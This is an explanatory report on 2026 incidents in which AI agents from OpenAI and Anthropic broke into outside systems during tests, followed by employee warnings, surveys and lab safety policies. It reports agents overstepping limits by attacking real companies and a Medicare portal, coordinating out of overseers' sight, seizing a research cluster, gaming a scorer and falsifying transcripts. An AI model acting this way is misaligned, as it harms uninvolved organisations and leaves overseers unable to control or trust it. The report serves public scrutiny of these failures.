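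Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that most of the attack came from a research model that the company never meant to release. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and login details. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that the agents also used four accounts on other online services.

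OpenAI first said that the agents had wanted the answers to their test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how an automatic scorer would mark them. It counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of these joined the attack. Many were working on tasks that turned out to be impossible. The attack didn't improve their scores, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were worried about. Some agents continued even after noting in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised.

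OpenAI had warning signs two months earlier. Agents in training began leaving each other messages in May, and late that month an OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet use. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant the messages were. They fixed the faults they could see, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments.

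Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came three days later. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the research model, delayed some training, restricted internet access in its tests and put more computing power into monitoring its models' reasoning. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

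For the independent investigation, two METR employees and one person from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period they examined, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later break-in to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI could also remove almost any non-public information from their report, though METR says that any important removals are noted in the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

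METR also admits that its wish not to discourage labs from inviting investigators in future affected some of its editing decisions, though it stands by its findings. Investigators who need a lab's invitation have a reason to soften their criticism. American air-crash investigators, by contrast, don't need an airline's permission to examine the wreckage or publish what they find.

### The Medicare portal

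The attack led OpenAI to search the records of its earlier tests, where it found a break-in from three weeks earlier. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, after the portal refused it some data. The agent read internal settings and lists of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calls the impact "relatively minor".

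Much of the anger in Australia was about the delay. Government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that OpenAI had logged the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach, it told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, by emailing an address meant for public tip-offs. The agency confirmed the weakness five days later and took the portal offline. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

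The government also had some interest in keeping the news quiet. While the investigation was still under way, the agency's head of cybersecurity said he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, and that it would now notify those affected immediately. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) also reports that the company was reviewing tests of its agents going back to November 2025. Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

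By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Outsiders can therefore examine only a small sample of the cases in detail.

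### Anthropic's tests and a shared contractor

After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic began checking 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Within a day it found that its models had broken into three organisations, in incidents going back to April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company notified all three on 27 July. By the time it told the public on 30 July, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

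The break-ins happened in test environments run by a contractor, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access. They then treated real companies as part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of one company's live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company that had nothing to do with the test.

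Anthropic at first described these cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were in a simulation. But Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, and did not stop for that reason in any of them. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed two alignment problems as well as poor security. The models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. A newer research model did stop once it recognised that its target was real, but Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from so few cases.

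In August, a larger search of about 481 million transcripts found a fourth case. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had got into outside systems in January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic has since given METR access to its staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, initially for eight weeks. These terms are much broader than OpenAI's.

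All four cases occurred in tests built by the same contractor. The Next Web had earlier reported breaches at three labs that shared a vendor, and the other two labs appear to be Meta and Google. The site says a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test. The evidence about Google is weaker. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian local news site bzh.life, reports that Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. Anthropic's January case came earlier, although the article calls Gemini's the first known case of its kind.

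When several labs rely on one contractor, a single mistake can expose outsiders to all their models. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that each environment is sealed, to tell the model what is off limits, and to monitor the model in real time.

Other incidents did not involve the contractor. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during tests in which the institute had deliberately given it access. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that Anthropic had set to practise tasks on random web pages, sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved killing. The tip went to a spam folder, so no detective saw it. Anthropic switched off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model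 Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). In December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that 20 visa applications had also been filed on an American government website during Anthropic's tests.

The table gives the 2026 dates for the five best-documented cases.

| Case | Happened | Lab discovered it | Lab told those affected | Became public |
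|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: outside systems | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | By 21 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

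Most of the delay came before the labs knew what had happened. Anthropic started telling the victims three days after it found the three break-ins. OpenAI took at least four weeks to tell Australia. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Philadelphia police called Anthropic's delay over the false tip "unacceptable". However, more than ten weeks of that delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip, and nine days came after.

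### Whether this is what testing is for

The labs reply that they test models before release because they don't yet know what the models can do. Anthropic adds that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the break-ins. Testing with those safeguards on would show how well they work, but not what a model could do if someone bypassed them.

Anthropic suspected that training on tasks that reward cheating makes a model more reckless, so it trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, this model attacked outside companies. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, behaved much less badly.

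That experiment harmed nobody, because another AI model simulated the outside world. A lab can learn a good deal about dangerous behaviour this way without exposing strangers to it. A car maker tests brakes on a closed track because they might fail. If it leaves the gate open and a car hits a neighbour's fence, it is still responsible for the damage, even though the test was meant to find bad brakes. The same applies to a lab whose model damages outside systems during a test.

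The tests did not reveal most of these failures. They measured hacking skill, and the break-ins stayed in the labs' records until the attack on Hugging Face led people to check them. The reply applies even less to the Medicare breach and the police tip, because neither model was taking a hacking test and both were using the open internet as part of their work.

Nobody had asked the outside organisations to take part. Hugging Face had to contain an attack across several of its clusters, and Services Australia took a public service offline. At the Sydney hearing, Kwon suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. This is sensible advice, since criminals will use AI agents too, but following it would mean that organisations whose systems OpenAI's agents entered pay for some of the protection.

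OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. On that view, a company is better off learning about a weakness from a lab that admits what happened than from a criminal. This is the "coming anyway" defence again, and it has some merit, because the weaknesses already existed. But security firms get permission before testing a company's defences, and the labs could do the same.

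Anthropic's account also contains some evidence that labs are moving too fast. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them. When it stopped to review them in April, it found problems in more than 10%. It suspects that the faults it missed contributed to the incidents. Anthropic does not say that it was hurrying because of its rivals, so this is weaker evidence that labs are racing each other.

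### From limited breaches to catastrophe

Most of what is known about these incidents comes from the labs themselves. According to The Next Web, researchers have said that OpenAI's agents used at least ten sites the company had not disclosed. Labs that search harder will report more incidents. OpenAI says it is spending over $500,000 a day on its review, which few developers could afford. A lab with no reported incidents may just not have looked, so the number of disclosures is a poor way to rank labs by safety.

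The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones. The records they would use may be unreliable, since METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. METR also had so much material that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

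The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that the first two disclosures did not establish an industry pattern, but said the risk was no longer hypothetical. The later cases make a pattern more likely but do not give a reliable rate. In Anthropic's first review, six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, a rate that would produce about 43 in a million runs. The rate would probably be much lower in properly sealed tests, but labs run so many tests that even rare behaviour will turn up regularly.

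These breaches are weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The damage was limited, and people stopped the agents. To take over the internet, as Amodei fears, agents would have to be far more capable and keep running while people tried to shut them down. But hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated for days without the company's knowledge, and some gained full control of one of its research clusters. Many accounts of how people might lose control of AI include both as early steps. Anthropic warned that the same behaviour could do much more harm in stronger models, according to Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

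### Inquiries and lawsuits

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy* reports that the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages on 14 October. It asked for documents about the incidents, marketing material and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the FTC planned to question the companies' top executives, and that eight state attorneys general had just sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws.

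Consumer law does not fit these incidents well. It can punish a company for misleading people about how safe its products are, but Hugging Face and Services Australia were not harmed in their capacity as customers of OpenAI.

Australia set up a task force and began considering whether the Medicare breach had broken its laws. After the minister responsible released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November, Information Age reported that the affair had strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. The government is also considering requiring companies to report cybersecurity incidents involving AI. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome such a requirement, and has asked the US Congress for a similar one.

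The European Union requires companies to report serious AI incidents, but as The Next Web points out, this duty begins only when a company knows that an incident has happened. A strict deadline would have made OpenAI tell Australia in August instead of September. It would not have shortened the seven months in which Anthropic did not know about its January case, unless the law also required labs to check their own records.

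## What lab employees, outside experts and the public say

Some of OpenAI's staff noticed agents leaving each other messages in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Lab employees use models outsiders have never seen, know unpublished test results, and hear managers explain their decisions. Their testimony is some of the best evidence of how a lab behaves. They have no such advantage when judging how fast a rival would have moved without their lab, or how likely AGI is to kill everyone.

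### The "right to warn"

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about the dangers of AI. The Hill reported that six of them stayed anonymous. The signatories argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the labs to account, but that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies. They wanted labs to stop forbidding criticism about risk, to provide anonymous ways of reporting it, and to allow open debate as long as it gave away no trade secrets.

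OpenAI had threatened to take back shares that departing employees had already earned unless they signed an agreement restricting what they could say, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Insiders Say They're Being Silenced About Danger*. Altman said he hadn't known about the clause and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it, but Vox found that he and other executives had signed paperwork implying they did know. OpenAI later withdrew the threat. It responded to the letter by saying it was proud of its safety record and that rigorous debate was crucial.

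One of the 13, William Saunders, had spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams. He wrote a set of principles for the AGI race, drawing on the history of the atomic bomb. He defines a lab as racing when it does something it would otherwise consider harmful because it thinks the world will be better off if it wins. He wants a racing lab to write down in advance when it would stop, check how close its rivals really are, and seriously try to negotiate. A lab that stopped could stay open, and its staff could work on making models of a fixed capability more reliable.

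Saunders also wants people without a financial stake to take part in any decision that risks a disaster. He suggests that benefits ten times as large as the risks might justify going ahead, but not benefits only slightly larger, because the estimates could easily be wrong. He considers it unacceptable to patch a single dangerous behaviour and carry on without understanding its cause. OpenAI's managers did something similar shortly before the attack on Hugging Face.

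Saunders's most useful testimony is about an internal discussion at OpenAI. The first draft of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, didn't say whether OpenAI would release a model that it had rated a "Critical" risk. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether the company might sometimes want to. Saunders and several others argued for a promise not to release such models unless the company could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI made one. But the chief executive still had the main say on whether a model was safe enough, and could overrule the company's safety advisers.

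Saunders's last principle is to notice when you can no longer uphold the others, and he thinks the safest default at that point is to leave. He left OpenAI after managers ignored his proposals. He had planned to leave quietly so as not to make trouble for colleagues who thought it was worth staying, but the company's agreements on criticism changed his mind.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Two years later, far more employees signed a letter of warning, "Pacing the Frontier". It appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later put the number at 1,324. The signatories wrote that the leading companies thought they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve too fast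 for people to understand or control it. They said competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

They asked the US government to back an international project to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they asked for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown.

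People who disagreed about much else supported this mild request. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping development. Another colleague, Geoff Penington, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder.

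Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thought the letter was still too soft. The letter opens by saying that AI could make the world dramatically better but that this isn't guaranteed. Soares replied that experts were arguing over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation was 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes.

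Signing this letter carried much less risk than signing the one in 2024. Amodei, several of his Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and both companies endorsed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A lab can also have a commercial reason to want a limit that binds its rivals. The letter is therefore good evidence that leaders at the labs had come to fear automated research, though it does little to show that staff were rebelling against their employers.

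It is harder to tell how many of their colleagues agreed. Andrew Trask, whose count Mowshowitz reprints, compared the early signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google and DeepMind's. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people. Some employees may never have seen the letter, and others may have supported it without signing. The blog post *We Should Slow Down* is "categorically in favor" of the petition, which its writer missed because of a holiday.

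### Resignations at Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, warning that the "world is in peril". Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes his complaint that the safety team constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. Two leading members of OpenAI's Superalignment team had left in 2024, saying that the company put financial gain ahead of reducing the danger.

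Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September attracted much more attention. He had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, including work on pre-training. AP's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports his accusation that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. He wrote that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", in posts that drew more than 100 million views. According to Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, Coxon left before his stock options vested. Giving them up is good evidence that he meant what he said, though he could still be wrong about his employers' motives.

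Joe Benton, who left Anthropic at about the same time, made a narrower claim that is easier to check. He told an interviewer that there was "no way to oversee" the models at the scale on which the company was training them, the Cyprus Mail reported. He said that if the labs kept up their pace, people wouldn't see problems fast enough to fix them. In its account of its hacking tests, Anthropic admitted that it had been producing training tasks faster than it could check them, which supports him on one point.

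An Anthropic spokesperson responded to Coxon in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, saying that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The spokesperson cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy. Safeguards that are strong for the industry could still be too weak for the models Anthropic is building, which was closer to Benton's concern.

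Employees who resign in protest are not typical of those who leave, let alone those who stay. An employee who is content with a lab's safety work and moves to a better-paid job has no reason to write about it. Resignation statements can show that certain problems exist, especially when people from different labs describe similar ones, but they don't show how common those problems are.

### Those who stay

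Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, wrote in September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His statement supports the first premise of the charge, that AGI could cause a catastrophe. He wrote it while still at the company, which shows that people who believe this don't always leave. But he took a smaller risk than an employee who accuses a manager of breaking a promise, because Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives similar warnings.

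Some employees stay because they think a safety-minded lab can do more good at the frontier than outside it. One Anthropic employee, replying to a critic online, said they had written down the lines the company must not cross and promised to quit if it crossed any of them. Such private limits resemble the exit strategy that Saunders recommends for labs. They guard against gradually accepting what would once have been unacceptable, although outsiders can't tell whether anyone keeps to them.

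Saunders's experience gives some support to the case for staying. He and his colleagues won a promise on Critical models because they were in the discussion. It also shows that such influence is fragile, because many or all of those who spoke up have since left OpenAI.

Staying can also pay extremely well. After Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, its 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion of them, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That averages about $44 million each, or at most about $17 million if the total includes the seven founders, who each hold more than $20 billion. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth still depended on the share price. That may make it easier for even sincere employees to believe their work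 is doing good.

Employees who own shares may also have a say in how strictly Anthropic is held to its mission. A trust set up to protect the mission can appoint four of the seven directors, but the founders and a majority of voting shareholders could together dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute, for example over delaying a model for further tests.

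Employees who talk to reporters anonymously can avoid some of these pressures, but readers can't judge their motives or how much they know. Axios' *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) describes widespread concern at Anthropic and OpenAI that releasing the newest internal models or continuing to train stronger ones may be unsafe. Reuters heard similar worries from employees. Axios' sources also said people at Anthropic commonly believe humanity should one day hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei called it absurd to attribute that view to him, though his denial doesn't settle what his employees believe. He said the report had confused government by AI with the automation of particular tasks.

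### What experts said labs should do

In the spring of 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, asked 92 experts from AGI labs, universities and civil society how labs should behave, and 51 replied. They rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* reports that, on average, 85% of respondents agreed with each statement and fewer than 5% disagreed. The table lists the five statements with the highest average ratings and the five with the lowest.

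| Practice | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Have third parties audit models | 1.8 |
| Restrict unsafe uses of models | 1.8 |
| Use red teams | 1.8 |
| Notify affected parties | 0.9 |
| Notify a government before deployment | 0.9 |
| Let labs scrutinise each other | 0.7 |
| Avoid jumps in capability | 0.6 |
| Notify other labs | 0.4 |

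The most popular practices let a lab keep building while it checks its work. Avoiding jumps in capability drew the most disagreement of any statement in the survey, at 16%, and is the item in the table that comes closest to limiting progress itself. The survey covered what AGI labs should do, but not whether anyone should run one.

GovAI chose respondents for their expertise and willingness to take part, so the sample doesn't represent AI researchers in general. Lab employees agreed with the statements more than academics did, with an average score of 1.54 compared with 1.16. That may be because some statements described things labs were already doing or planning. The researchers also suspected that vague wording had raised agreement, since it is easier to support an audit in principle than one with particular terms.

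Almost all the respondents wanted third-party audits. METR has since examined both OpenAI and Anthropic, but OpenAI limited what METR could investigate, and Anthropic limited what METR could publish.

Almost all of them also wanted tests for dangerous capabilities, and labs now run many. But some of those tests harmed outsiders, and labs have not always disclosed the harm quickly. Google admitted to the Gemini break-ins in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

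### Wider surveys and polls

Larger surveys of AI researchers have found much less agreement about the pace of AI progress than GovAI found about good practice. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance of advanced AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5%. When asked what speed of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose slower than at present, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. Only about 15% of those invited replied. The survey also predates the incidents of 2026, so opinion may well have changed.

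In surveys published in April 2025, the Pew Research Center questioned 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the United States, who had written or presented work for AI conferences. Fifty-six per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. People who choose a career in AI were probably more hopeful about it than most to begin with, and many of them earn their living from it. But similar shares of both groups, 56% of the experts and 58% of the public, worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

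Gallup asked 3,128 American adults about speed more directly in the spring of 2025. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, and 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Gallup didn't specify how much slower development would be or what people would lose by waiting, and some who chose caution might not accept a long delay to a cure for cancer.

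Neither poll asked whether particular labs make the world safer, and most people know too little about the labs to judge. Public opinion still matters under Saunders's principles, because the risk falls on everyone and he thinks a decision to take it needs the broadest legitimate authority available.

The Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, reported that more than 50,000 people had signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a moratorium on superintelligence. The cause therefore has many committed supporters, but a petition counts only people who agree, so unlike a poll it can't show what share of the public they make up.

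### The campaign against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for rules that suit it and using its safe image to win over investors, employees and the public. The National counted at least 80 prominent signatories (*Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, 2026).

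The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and two people who helped build the field. Paul Rosenbloom created the Sigma architecture, and Geoffrey Irving once urged DeepMind to train bigger language models. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the movement to develop AI as fast as possible, also signed, as did Émile Torres, a leading critic of people who want this. Dellinger (2026) thinks the statement is vague enough for almost anyone to sign (*The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*).

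Its complaint about "self-serving regulation" covers opposite objections. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the Center for AI Safety says Anthropic tried to weaken safety bills in California and New York, while Verdon fears that Anthropic will impose safety rules on everyone else. The long list of distinguished signatories shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but they may want different things done about it.

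Some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a rival of Anthropic, though he left in 2025. Self-interest may also have kept others from signing. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that numerous safety groups privately agreed with the statement but feared losing relationships or future funding if they signed. Outsiders can't check this without knowing which groups he means. Nathan Lambert, who campaigns for open-weight models, said he didn't sign because he found the statement too strong, though he considers Anthropic "power seeking".

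The accusation about self-improving AI has good documentary support. In the papers for its share sale, Anthropic wrote that "each new version of a Claude model directly accelerates development of the next", as The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. The physicist Max Tegmark, another signatory, says the company warns of disaster in public and boasts to investors in private, but the company made the boast in a public filing.

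The statement concedes that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but singles out Anthropic for claiming to be different. Someone could agree with the whole statement and still prefer Anthropic to lead, because a company can be unsafe but less dangerous than its competitors.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. When trading opened the next day, Amodei promised that the company would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). This promise addresses the accusation of recklessness only if people trust Anthropic to decide when it has waited long enough.

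## Written safety promises and how they have been kept

When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as safety required. Nobody can check whether he keeps that promise, because he did not say what would count as long enough. The labs' written promises are easier to check because most specify a condition and what the lab will do if it is met. Outsiders can ask who decides whether the condition has been met and what the lab did when it was.

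### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It planned to settle the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

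A lab that kept this promise would leave the race when racing was most dangerous, which would be a strong answer to the charge that it makes rivals hurry. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the other project shared its values, took safety seriously enough and was likely to succeed. The promise also applies only when OpenAI is behind, so two labs that were level could race to the end without either having to stop.

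In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later cited the clause as one of the ways its structure discouraged racing. Another was the cap on investors' returns, which the company abolished when it restructured in 2025. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement at that time.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published that April, lists five principles for the company, and the clause is not among them. Altman expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. He left room for a pause but did not say when OpenAI would have to stop. Euronews (2026) reported the change as the end of the promise to step aside. It also quoted a blog post in which Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes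 people do crazy things, and argued for sharing the technology so that nobody has the ring. On that view, it would be a mistake to help one careful project finish first.

The charter's status is unclear. It was still on OpenAI's website in June, when OpenAI (2026) described the new principles as the guide to its work. Altman had promised to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change, but he did not mention the clause or explain why he had left it out.

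OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the condition, and it would be hard to prove that one did. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away but could also take much longer, so he did not claim better-than-even odds of it arriving that soon.

American antitrust law may also be an obstacle. It restricts agreements in which competitors limit their output or divide up a market, and Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution could deter labs from working together on safety. He suggests new legislation or official guidance to protect such cooperation, including agreements to pause if a model breaches a safety threshold. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance in 2024. The law mainly affects the second half of OpenAI's promise, to start assisting a rival, because that would require an agreement, while a company can generally stop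 competing on its own.

### How a safety framework works

Most of the labs' promises about dangerous models are now in safety frameworks, written policies that link what a model can do to the safeguards it requires. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies. Anthropic sees this as a success for its race to the top. It deserves some of the credit, since OpenAI followed within three months, but governments also pushed for frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them.

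One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic starts with quick tests of what a model knows about biology. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), its announcement of an earlier revision of the policy, its models now pass most of these tests. The company therefore can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that a novice could use the models to make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

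Because of this doubt, Anthropic switched on a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, in May 2025. Separate AI systems called classifiers check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous material. Trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and it has tightened security to make the model's weights harder to steal.

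Anthropic also set itself the goal of building an automated system that could match all its paid outsiders combined at finding such weaknesses. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company compared the system with the rewards programmes it ran between April and September 2026, judged the result itself, and declared the goal met almost three months early.

The company also judges whether a model is safe enough to release. Its chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that protects Anthropic's mission. At least 200 employees see the full risk report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. These arrangements make it harder to hide a bad decision but leave the decision with the people running the business.

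### Anthropic's promise to pause

As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this to mean that Anthropic would stop if necessary, whatever its rivals did.

The promise always had an exception, which Anthropic later widened. Williams and Freund explain that in 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, which could easily happen in a race between several companies.

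The policy also changed in other ways. The table shows the revisions that most affected what Anthropic had to do.

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause, with an exception for extreme emergencies |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider exception for careless rivals, and six months between tests instead of three |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
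| 3.0 | February 2026 | No promise to pause, but new risk reports and public safety goals |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |

Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it broke the letter of the policy in its first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out standard techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and others could not establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible given how weak the models of 2024 were. But it responded partly by relaxing the rules, allowing more time between tests and accepting that it could not yet predict the margin with confidence.

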